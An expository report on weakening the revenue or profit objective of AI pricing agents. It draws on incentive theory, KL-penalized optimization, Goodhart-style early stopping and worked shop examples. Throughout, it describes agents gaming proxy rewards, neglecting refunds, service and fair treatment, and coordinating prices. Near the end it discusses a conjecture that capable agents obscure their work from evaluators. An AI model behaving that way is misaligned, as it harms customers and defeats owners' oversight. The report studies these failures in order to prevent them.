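# Weakening the revenue objective of AI pricing agents: methods, costs and what they protect

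## What is a low-powered incentive, and what might a pricing agent neglect?

A pricing agent is a system that sets prices for a person or firm, called the owner here and the principal in economics. It may be a program trained on past sales, an optimizer that computes prices from estimated demand, or a language model that reads an instruction and replies with a price list. The owner has to give the agent a measurable objective, and revenue or profit is the obvious choice because the owner already records it.

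Owners want more than that. Most would like the agent to honour valid refunds, for instance, but few include refunds in the quantity it maximizes. That quantity is a proxy objective, which stands in for the true objective of everything the owner wants, measured or not. Anything the owner wants that the proxy leaves out is an unmeasured duty.

Economists see the same difficulty with human workers, and they usually advise paying only weakly for measured results when a job also has duties that nobody can measure. A low-powered incentive is a reward that rises only a little, or not at all, with measured results. In *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, Lafontaine and Slade (2013) write an agent's pay as a fixed wage plus a share α of sales, where α is the power of the incentive. The agent is a salaried employee when α = 0, and keeps everything the sales bring in and bears all the risk when α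 = 1.

A single business can use incentives from both ends of that range. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the paper behind the advice, gives fast food as an example. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales after paying the chain. The manager of a company-owned restaurant did much the same job but typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

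For a pricing agent, the advice could take several forms. The owner can use a blended objective, a weighted sum of revenue or profit and other terms, and give revenue less weight. The owner can also tie the agent to a reference policy, an existing way of setting prices, so that the agent is penalized for departing from it. A third option is a revenue target, a level of revenue or profit that counts as enough. An agent that stops there satisfices. The owner can also use a capped reward, which stops rising once the measured result passes a ceiling, as some sales commissions do. What each form protects, and how much it reduces performance, depends on which duties are at risk and on why weak pay works for people.

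### Five duties of a price-setter

The first thing a pricing agent might neglect is honest dealing, which includes paying refunds that customers are entitled to. A refund lowers revenue on the day the shop pays it, and so does telling a customer that the cheaper model would do. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, uses the American bank Wells Fargo as a warning. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their results daily. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation by far the larger loss.

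Equal treatment of similar customers is harder to see from the outside. Two people who want the same thing at the same time and cost the same to serve should get the same price, but an agent that maximizes revenue always has a reason to charge each of them the most they will pay. The customer who pays more rarely learns of the other price, so the sales record shows two completed sales and no complaint.

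Holmström and Milgrom give lasting goodwill, which they define as how satisfied and loyal the customers are, as an example of something a sales force builds that is impossible to measure. Surveys and ratings are of limited help because, as Holmström observes, unhappy customers complain more readily than happy ones report, and some of the most important customers have no time for feedback. If an agent doubles a price during a shortage, the extra revenue is recorded that week, but the effects of customers' resentment show up in the figures months later, if at all.

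Service and upkeep include the help desk, repairs, clean premises and spare stock. Cutting them raises profit at once, while the harm comes later and irregularly. A slight delay in repairing a backup system therefore looks almost harmless to the person who decides on it. Holmström suggests that this problem probably contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where pressure on the exploration arm for measurable results compromised safety.

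The last duty is not to coordinate prices with rivals. Sellers who together keep prices supracompetitive, meaning above the level that independent competition would produce, all earn more. A breach of this duty therefore looks like good performance in the owner's accounts, even though the owner may object to coordination for legal or moral reasons.

### Why weak pay can be the best pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute about paying teachers by test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and good writing. The formal model reduces this to an agent who puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The owner can measure the first, with some random error, but not the second. The agent is paid a fixed wage plus α for every unit of the measured result. Effort costs the agent C(t₁, t₂), and the agent dislikes risk.

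The agent adds effort to each task until the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal pay. On the measured task, marginal pay is α, so the agent stops when marginal cost reaches α. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so the agent stops when marginal cost reaches zero, the point beyond which more effort becomes a burden.

If the owner raises α, the agent does more of the measured task. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, this makes each unit of the unmeasured task more tiring. Its marginal cost rises above zero, and the agent cuts back on it until that cost is zero again. Each added unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which a unit of effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost.

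So an extra unit of measured effort brings the owner its direct benefit, B₁, and loses the benefit of the displaced work, which is B₂ times C₁₂/C₂₂. The best pay rate is this net benefit, scaled down for risk:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

In the denominator, r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and C₁₁ is how steeply the measured task's marginal cost rises as the agent puts more effort into it. Noisy measurement makes the agent's pay risky, so the owner has to compensate the agent for that risk, and a lower rate keeps the compensation small. With perfect measurement, the denominator is 1 and the rate depends only on the numerator.

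In a case without noise, suppose a unit of measured effort is worth 10 to the owner and a unit of unmeasured effort is worth 8. The own-cost terms C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and the cross-cost term C₁₂ is 0.5. Each unit of effort that pay attracts to the measured task displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, worth 4. The best rate of pay for measured effort is therefore 10 − 4 = 6. If the tasks did not compete, C₁₂ would be zero and the best rate would be 10.

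Working out what the agent does at each rate requires a cost function that includes some amount of work the agent does willingly. One that fits the numbers is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 12(t₁ + t₂), where the last term is the satisfaction of doing the job. The joint surplus in the table is the owner's benefit minus the agent's cost.

| Pay rate α | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Joint surplus |
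|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 264 |
| 10 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 253 |

An owner who could measure and reward both tasks would want 16 units of the first and 12 of the second, for a surplus of 296. The best rate produces the ideal 16 units of the measured task but only 4 units of the unmeasured one, a third of the ideal amount. Full-strength pay would leave only 1.3 units of the unmeasured task, so weak pay reduces the neglect here without eliminating it. The fixed wage protects the unmeasured task best but ranks last overall, because the owner gives up too much of the measurable work.

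The ranking is sensitive to the inputs. If unmeasured effort were worth 20 a unit, the formula would give a rate of zero. Above 20, the rate would be negative, meaning the owner would do best to penalize measured output. If the two tasks helped each other, with a cross-cost term of −0.5, the best rate would be 14, which is more than measured effort is worth by itself, because rewarding measured effort would also increase unmeasured effort. To decide how strongly to reward revenue, an owner therefore needs to know, at least roughly, whether the other duties compete with revenue or complement it.

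Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the agent divides a single supply of effort between tasks and finds an hour on one exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other. Their example is a contractor who remodels a house. Finishing on time can be measured, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice cannot, and without them the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. In this case, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time.

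The proof takes three steps. With any positive bonus, however small, only hours spent on punctuality raise the contractor's pay, so the contractor spends every hour on punctuality and the job is worthless. With a negative bonus, the contractor does nothing about punctuality and works fewer hours in total. With no bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task, works as many hours as come without strain, and can split them however the homeowner asks. The result holds even if the contractor has no fear of risk. In this version of the model, cutting the bonus from 90% to 1% therefore does nothing for the unmeasured task, and only removing the bonus helps.

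Both versions assume that an agent with no bonus to earn still works, and divides the work as told. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this openly, writing that a worker may take pleasure in working up to some limit and that incentives are only necessary beyond it. Up to that limit, an agent with a single stock of effort is indifferent to how it is divided, and so is willing to follow the owner's preference. *Low-powered incentives*, a theoretical paper about workplaces with little incentive pay, gives another reason why people on fixed pay work. Many firms keep everyone except those they judge unsatisfactory, often by subjective criteria, and in simple workplaces this can be enough for an efficient outcome. The theory does not carry over directly to optimizers, because a pricing system has neither pleasure in work nor a job to lose unless somebody builds in a substitute.

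Not all of a price-setter's failures come from competition for effort. Refusing a refund, for example, takes no more work than granting it. Holmström calls this kind of problem misalignment, where some activity raises the measured result but is of no use to the owner. Suppose useful work and manipulation each add one unit to the measured result, and the cost of each to the agent is half the square of the amount. An agent who earns α per unit does α of both. At the full rate of 1, the useful work is worth 1 and the two activities together cost 1, so the surplus is zero. At a rate of one half, the surplus is a quarter. At a rate of zero, it is zero again, because this agent does no work without pay. Weak pay is again best, but here the reason is that it reduces manipulation, even though it also reduces useful work.

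Owners can also influence an agent without changing its pay rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that constraints can partly replace incentives, since an agent forbidden from a competing activity gives up less by doing the desired one. They also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, then reward the first strongly and the second weakly. A shop applies this division if its pricing agent pursues revenue while a salaried clerk handles refunds, and the agent's incentive can then stay strong.

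### Petrol stations and buses

There is less evidence from real workplaces than there is theory. *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice* (Slade, 1996) tested the multitask idea on contracts between private, integrated oil companies and their service stations in Vancouver. The setting is close to this report's subject because some station operators were literally pricing agents. *Strategic Motives for Vertical Separation* (Slade, 1998) examined which operators in the city the companies allowed to set the retail price.

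Petrol station operators usually run a second business, such as car repair or a convenience store. Slade (1996) compared stations with different second businesses to see how strongly their contracts rewarded petrol sales. To measure how far the two businesses complement each other, Slade looked at whether the price of one affects demand for the other, whether their risks move together, and how easily effort on one replaces effort on the other. Petrol incentives were stronger at stations that repaired cars, which complements petrol sales less, than at stations with convenience stores.

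This differs from the arithmetic above, in which tasks that help each other call for stronger pay, because in Lafontaine and Slade's account of the model the operator keeps all the profit from the second business. A store's takings are likely to rise and fall with the petrol trade, so an operator who already carries the whole risk of the store would have to be paid more to take on petrol risk as well. Such an operator probably also has a reason to attract motorists without any petrol commission, since some of them will buy something in the store.

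The study supports the general point that sensible pay for one task depends on the agent's other tasks, but little more. Slade observed which contracts the companies chose, and did not measure how much weaker pay reduced petrol sales or whether it prevented the neglect of other tasks. The second business was also not an unmeasured duty, because the operator earned a living from it. The pattern has a rival explanation too. Lafontaine and Slade treat service bays, in the same Vancouver data, as a sign that the operator's own effort matters more to sales, and a simple single-task model already recommends stronger incentives in that case.

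Bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, show more directly what is lost when incentives are weak. Until 2007, most drivers there earned a share of each fare and the rest earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two pay systems on similar routes, using accident records and the intervals between bus arrivals.

The working paper of the same title, Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2005), describes how the incentive worked. The fare was 310 pesos, about 50 US cents, of which a driver on incentive pay kept 10% to 20%. A driver close behind another bus finds the stops empty, so drivers tried to keep their distance from the bus ahead or pass it. Freelancers known as *sapos* (frogs) stood at bus stops, wrote down when each bus came through, and sold the times to the drivers who followed. In a survey of drivers on this system, 63% said they always tried to overtake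 another bus when travelling together with it.

Johnson and colleagues found that waits were 13% shorter on the routes with incentive pay, because the buses bunched together less, but that these routes had 67% more accidents per kilometre. *Report Report Report 1*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives the rates as 10.03 accidents per million kilometres under incentive pay and 5.98 under the fixed wage.

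In the published figures, passengers of fixed-wage drivers waited about 15% longer than passengers whose drivers had stronger pay incentives, but the fixed-wage drivers had about 40% fewer accidents per kilometre. (The working paper had put the difference in waiting nearer 10%.) Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of passengers' time and the harm caused by a crash, though most transport authorities would probably accept it readily.

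Drivers were not paid directly for short waits or safe driving, but incentive pay affected both. Waits became shorter because a well-spaced bus collects more fares, and driving became less safe because a bus that overtakes another also collects more. The same strong incentive therefore helped one unmeasured duty and harmed another. The fixed wage reversed both effects, so driving became safer but the owner lost the shorter waits that incentive pay had produced without being designed to.

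The comparison is weakened because no one assigned the pay systems at random. The fixed-wage drivers worked for just two companies, and Johnson (2004) notes in *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, a bulletin for the United Nations' economic commission for the region, that both had new concessions. These companies may have differed from the others in their vehicles, training or choice of drivers, and any of these could account for part of the gap in accidents. Still, the drivers' own reports of overtaking strongly suggest that pay accounts for at least some of it.

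Experiments avoid that problem because they can change the strength of a reward while the workplace stays the same. Schneider's *Promoting Best Practices in a Multitask Workplace* reports field experiments at a car-repair firm that wanted its mechanics to use checklists during inspections. Weak incentives for using the checklists produced much better outcomes than strong ones, which pulled time away from repairs, as in the two-task model.

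### A shop to work with

We can use one numerical example to compare the different ways of weakening a revenue objective. A shop sells one product, which costs it 20 per unit. At price p, customers buy 100 − p units, so the shop's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of 60, when the shop sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, for a total of 1,600.

Some buyers would have paid more than 60, and the keenest would have paid nearly 100. Consumer surplus is the total buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay. With this demand, it is the area of a right triangle with two sides of 40, which is 800. This surplus goes to the buyers, and it is part of the owner's true objective only if the owner wants to include it.

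The shop can also spend an amount s on service, such as answering questions, fixing faults and accepting returns without argument. This lowers profit by s. The service is worth 40√s to the owner, who values lasting goodwill and wants to run a decent shop, but measured profit includes none of that value. For simplicity, assume that service does not change current demand, so the owner and a profit-maximizing agent would both set a price of 60 and differ only in their choice of s.

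The owner wants to spend on service until one more unit of money buys exactly one unit of value. The marginal value of service is 20/√s, which equals 1 at s = 400. Measured profit includes the cost of service but not its value, so an agent that maximizes measured profit chooses s = 0.

| Service spending s | Measured profit | Unmeasured value of service | Total for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
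| 100 | 1,500 | 400 | 1,900 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,900 |

Most of the loss from neglect is cheap to avoid. The owner loses 400 when the agent spends nothing on service. Spending 100 recovers 300 of that, and spending another 300 recovers the remaining 100. An owner who sees only the profit column would still rank the agent that spends nothing highest.

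## Does shrinking a reward weaken an optimizer's incentive?

An owner cannot protect service by shrinking the pricing agent's reward for every plan by the same factor. In the example shop, the agent charges 60 and spends nothing on service because that plan gives the highest measured profit, 1,600. The same plan at a price of 52 gives 1,536. If the owner credits the agent with only a tenth of the profit, the two plans score 160 and 153.6. Every other plan's score also falls to a tenth of what it was, so the ranking stays the same, and the agent still charges 60 and spends nothing on service.

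Multiplying any reward by a positive number doesn't change how plans rank by expected reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this positive linear scaling. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking either, as *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes, so it would not soften the agent's behaviour. Multiplying by zero makes all plans tie, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties, which may not suit the owner.

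A smaller commission changes what people do because they care about more than pay. Effort is tiring, so a worker who earns less per unit stops sooner. Halving both the pay and the worker's dislike of effort would not change when they stop. The strength of an incentive is therefore the ratio of the reward to whatever opposes it.

Workers weigh pay against more than effort. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal, criticism or guilt. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for boxes will ignore the vase, and would still ignore it if the reward for each box were halved.

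Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine, because designers cannot foresee every case, may find it too much work to write them all down, and do not always know how to turn what they want into a reward that a system can learn from. They also discuss Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice that it is sometimes best to reward the measurable task weakly or not at all. Their example is a self-driving car with a good reward for speed and a much less reliable one for driving cooperatively. Reducing the reward for speed can help, but only because the reward for cooperation stays at full size. If speed were the only reward, reducing it would not change how the car drives.

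### What can push back in a machine

The most direct counterweight to profit is another term in the reward. If the agent is also rewarded for customer ratings, halving the weight on profit doubles the relative weight of ratings. A penalty for departing from a reference policy works similarly, because the agent has to weigh extra profit against the penalty.

Limited search also restrains an agent, but shrinking the reward does not strengthen that restraint. An agent that generates twenty price lists at random and keeps the most profitable will probably miss the most extreme ones, but halving the reward does not change which of the twenty it keeps. To restrain the agent further, the owner would have to reduce the number of lists it generates.

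Shrinking the reward can weaken its effect on an agent that learns gradually if training stops early. Simple training methods change the agent in steps proportional to the slope of the reward, so halving the reward halves each step, and the same amount of training changes the agent less. However, many common methods rescale their steps automatically, which cancels most of this effect.

Finally, a system may already have dispositions from earlier training. A language model trained on human writing and human feedback may deal honestly with customers without being told to. An instruction to raise revenue would then compete with that habit, and the owner cannot look up the habit's strength as they could a weight in a formula.

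### The penalized optimum

The effect of reward size is easiest to calculate when the agent pays a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Let ρ(p) be the probability that the reference policy charges price p, and π(p) the probability that the agent does. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(p)/ρ(p)) over the prices the agent chooses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. With r(p) as the reward for price p and β as the strength of the penalty, the agent maximizes

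Σ π(p) r(p) − β Σ π(p) log(π(p)/ρ(p)).

Giving a little more probability to price p changes this sum at the rate r(p) − β[log(π(p)/ρ(p)) + 1]. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every price, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one price to another. So log(π(p)/ρ(p)) equals r(p)/β plus a constant, and

π(p) = ρ(p) · exp(r(p)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chance of a price is its reference probability times an exponential of its reward. The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so halving the reward is the same as doubling β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, who use this formula for language models, call 1/β the reward strength.

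In a simple example, a shop's pricing agent can charge 60 or 52. Its reward is profit in hundreds, which is 16 at the higher price and 15.36 at the lower. The reference policy charges each price half the time, and β is 1. The odds of the higher price are exp(16 − 15.36) = exp(0.64), or about 1.9 to 1, so the agent charges 60 about 65% of the time. If the owner halves the reward, the gap between the two rewards shrinks to 0.32 and the agent charges 60 about 58% of the time. This lowers average profit only slightly, from about 1,578 to 1,573, and raises average consumer surplus from about 922 to 948.

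The units matter as much as the multiplier. If the owner counted profit in single units instead of hundreds and left β at 1, the gap would be 64 and the agent would charge 60 practically every time. Calling an agent's profit reward "small" therefore means little without the value of β.

The exponential form is not an arbitrary choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from axioms about rational choice, including the requirement that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. Skalse and colleagues discuss a version without a reference policy, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. That amounts to a reference policy under which every price is equally likely. (They write β for what is 1/β here.)

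A weak reward also preserves the faults of the reference policy. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the slanted one at 1. With β = 1, the penalized optimum still gives the slanted answer about 77% of the time. If the designer exaggerates the preference, with rewards of 3 and 0, the slanted share falls to about 31%. Similarly, if a shop's old pricing habits included refusing valid refunds, a weaker profit reward would keep the agent closer to those habits.

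### How bad can an incomplete objective get?

The shop's agent cuts service to zero, but the owner still gets 1,600 out of a possible 2,000. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when the owner's loss can be unlimited. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the owner's utility rises with each one. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one far enough requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world to increase a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

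Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Their example is a content recommendation service whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1. The other two fall to their minimum, and if that is zero, total utility is about 14.1.

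That loss is limited, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is unlimited. The first is that, for any utility level, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low minimum value. When both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually lowers the owner's utility to any given level. The theorem covers every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, so it also covers a profit reward multiplied by 0.01.

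None of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove involves shrinking the reward. In one, the agent must keep every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy matches the owner's utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the owner. But the agent must then avoid affecting things that nobody has listed, which they admit is difficult.

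Another remedy is for the owner to update the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent moves slowly between updates and does not waste resources. If the agent might waste resources, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining frequent updates with a ban on side effects reaches the owner's optimum, but requires the demanding assumptions of both methods.

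The example shop meets only some of the conditions. Its two attributes, measured profit and the value of service, compete because spending on service comes out of profit. The states worth at least a given amount also form a bounded set. But spending on service cannot go below zero, and at zero the owner still has 1,600. The agent neglects service completely, as the first result predicts, but the owner loses only 400 as a result.

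Neglecting other duties can do much more harm. Suppose each unit of valid refunds that the agent withholds adds 1 to profit and costs the owner 5 in lost trust. If customers are owed 100, withholding everything leaves the owner 400 worse off, and if they are owed 10,000, the loss is 40,000. Wells Fargo suffered a loss of this kind when its false accounts cost the bank far more than they earned. It therefore matters a great deal how much harm a pricing agent can do by neglecting each duty completely.

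The theorem drew similar comments before publication. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee summarized it as roughly the claim that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review included doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. The assumption that all attributes compete is also too strong for many shops. If good service brings customers back within the period the agent measures, a profit-maximizing agent will pay for some of it.

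### Stopping before the damage

Optimizing a proxy often does good before it does harm. Suppose the shop starts with a price of 40 and spends 400 on service. In each round of training, the agent moves the price a tenth of the remaining distance to 60 and cuts service spending by 20. Both changes raise measured profit. The figures below are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Rounds of training | Measured profit | Unmeasured value of service | Total for the owner |
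|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 690 | 1,850 |
| 10 | 1,350 | 570 | 1,920 |
| 15 | 1,480 | 400 | 1,880 |
| 20 | 1,590 | 0 | 1,590 |

At first the better price outweighs the loss of service, and the owner does best after 10 or 11 rounds. By round 20 the whole gain is gone. Measured profit rises throughout, so the owner cannot tell from it when to stop. With a reward half as large and the same training method, each round would close a twentieth of the gap and cut 10 from service. The agent would follow nearly the same path at half the speed, and would still ruin the service if trained for long enough.

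*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a safe stopping point for training without observing the true objective. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is then a linear function of the point, so a reward corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a face, then along that face, which may lead away from the true objective.

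The owner has to supply θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true objective. Training stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain available in the proxy's own direction. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain falls below half its full rate. At exactly half, the path makes an angle of 60° with the proxy. The true objective could lie another 30° away, at a right angle to the path, so if the path turned any further from the proxy, training could reduce the true objective.

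Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there prevents a fall in the true objective, whichever candidate within the angle θ of the proxy it turns out to be. If training gives steadily diminishing returns, no other point on the training path has a better worst case. Both sides of the stopping rule are proportional to the proxy reward, so halving that reward does not move the stopping point.

The experiments tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule also reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. About four fifths of the experiments had no such fall to prevent, so much of this loss came from applying the rule where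 it wasn't needed.

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true objective lies outside the assumed angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Few shop owners could say how large the angle is between profit and everything they want, though Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a limited number of expert judgements.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximizes λ times a proxy minus a KL penalty, so λ corresponds to 1/β above. The baseline is the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the owner's wishes. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some positive λ beat this baseline even if the proxy conveys very little information about what the owner wants. They call this Goldilocks' law, since too much optimization can be catastrophic in their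 model. The theorem guarantees that a good λ exists but does not give its value. They also point out that limiting an agent this way limits the good it can do.

In practice, developers rely on warning signs and outside checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists indicators for when to halt training before performance collapses, stronger penalties for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and limits on how hard a deployed system searches for high-scoring answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system against human judgements not used in training. A shop could similarly have a person check a sample of refund decisions during training, and stop training when the decisions get worse.

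### A multitask model of reward hacking

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' two-task model to artificial agents to explain reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score without doing what its designers intended. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and an evaluator scores only some of them. If an aspect is worth w to the owner and earns a reward r, the agent acts as though its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the score instead of values it has absorbed from the owner. An unscored aspect has a weight of only (1 − λ)w.

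To see when a smaller reward helps in this model, suppose revenue and service are each worth 1, only revenue is scored, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, while the owner would like an even split. With λ = ½ and r = 1, the weights are 1 and ½, so revenue gets 80% of the effort and service 20%. Halving the reward changes the split to about 69% and 31%, and as the reward approaches zero, the split approaches even. A smaller reward helps because the agent's absorbed values then count for relatively more. When λ is close to 1, those values have almost no weight, so halving the reward has hardly any effect.

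Wang and Huang prove that, whenever λ is above zero and some aspects go unscored, the agent puts too little effort into every unscored aspect that deserves any, and the owner loses value. The proof is sound, though as they note, the conclusion is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. They also prove that evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what matters as an agent gains tools, if each pair of tools can interact in new ways and spending on evaluation does not keep up.

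Some of their other results are wrong. They state that a scored aspect gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value. In the example with the halved reward, revenue earns ½ and is worth 1, yet it gets 69% of the effort instead of 50%. They judge each weight by its absolute size, but only the ratios between weights affect the agent's choice.

They also conclude that distortion must grow as evaluators cover a smaller share of quality, but in their own model it can shrink. With λ = ½ and r = 1, the owner loses about 5% of the achievable value when evaluators score one of two equally valuable aspects, but about 0.5% when they score one of a hundred. If they score nothing, the agent divides its effort perfectly, much like the contractor on a fixed wage.

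Wang and Huang give an intuitive argument, but no proof, for their claim that better evaluation and better-absorbed values reinforce each other. They also make two conjectures. The first is that, above some level of capability, an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. A pricing agent might do this with discounts so intricate that no auditor could tell whether similar customers paid similar prices. The second is that greater capability could then leave the owner worse off. They offer a partial analysis of both conjectures but no experiments.

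## What happens when revenue is only one term of the objective?

Shrinking a profit reward changes nothing when profit is all the agent pursues, but it matters once the objective has a second term. Suppose the owner of the example shop gives the pricing agent a blended objective, in which profit has weight w and consumer surplus has weight 1 − w. Leaving service aside for the moment, the agent chooses the price p that maximizes

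w(p − 20)(100 − p) + (1 − w)(100 − p)²/2.

The first part is weighted profit and the second is weighted consumer surplus. A small rise in price changes profit at the rate 120 − 2p. It reduces consumer surplus at the rate 100 − p, because each of the 100 − p buyers pays that much more. The agent settles where the weighted effects cancel out:

w(120 − 2p) = (1 − w)(100 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives

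p = (220w − 100)/(3w − 1).

The useful range of w is 0.5 to 1. At w = 1 the price is 60, as before. At w = 0.5 the agent gives equal weight to money the buyer keeps and money the seller receives, so it prices the product at cost. Below 0.5 it sells at a loss, and at about 0.45 it gives the product away.

| Weight on profit w | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
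| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 0.9 | 57.6 | 1,594 | 897 | 2,491 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 | 2,688 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

The first steps away from pure profit cost the shop little because the profit curve is flat at its peak. In this shop, setting the price d below 60 lowers profit by d², so a cut of 1 costs the shop 1 and a cut of 8 costs it 64. The first cut of 1 gives buyers about 40, since 40 of them each pay 1 less. Moving from w = 1 to w = 0.9 therefore costs the shop 6 and gives buyers 97. Moving from 0.75 to 0.6 costs the shop 336 and gives buyers 648, less than twice as much. The early steps should also cost little in most other shops, since any smooth profit curve is flat at its peak.

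The weight w also sets the rate at which the agent trades profit for buyer surplus. At the chosen price, the last unit of profit given up adds w/(1 − w) units of buyer surplus, which is 9 at w = 0.9, 3 at w = 0.75 and 1.5 at w = 0.6. An owner who would give up a unit of profit only if buyers gained at least three units of surplus should choose w = 0.75.

### Service is still neglected

Adding consumer surplus to the objective does not reward the agent for spending on service, because in this shop service does not affect what people will pay for the product. That spending still lowers profit, so the agent spends nothing on service at any positive w.

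The blend makes some owners worse off. An owner who values profit and service but not buyers' savings gets 1,536 at w = 0.75, which is 64 less than the 1,600 from the agent that pursues profit alone. This owner gets nothing in return, because the blend protects nothing they care about. If buyers' savings are part of the true objective, the lower price is a gain, but the owner still loses the same 400 from neglected service.

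The consumer surplus term also doesn't protect equal treatment. It adds up the gains of all buyers, so taking 5 from one buyer and giving 5 to another leaves it unchanged.

A blended objective protects what its other terms measure. Suppose the owner could measure the value of service, 40√s for spending of s, and gave it weight 1 − w and profit weight w. The agent would then spend [20(1 − w)/w]² on service. With equal weights that is 400, the ideal amount. With w = 0.75 it is only 44, but this still recovers 222 of the 400 in value lost when the agent neglects service. As with the price, a modest weight recovers much of the loss, provided that it is attached to the right quantity.

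### Revenue and profit are different objectives

Before setting any weight, the owner has to decide whether the agent should pursue revenue or profit. The shop's revenue, p(100 − p), peaks at a price of 50, where the shop takes in 2,500 and makes a profit of 1,500. At the profit-maximizing price of 60, it takes in 2,400 and makes a profit of 1,600.

An agent that maximizes revenue ignores the unit cost of 20, so it charges less than one that maximizes profit. It sets the same price as an agent that maximizes a blend of profit and consumer surplus with w = 5/7, or about 0.71. An owner who tells an agent to maximize revenue has therefore weakened the profit objective, perhaps without meaning to.

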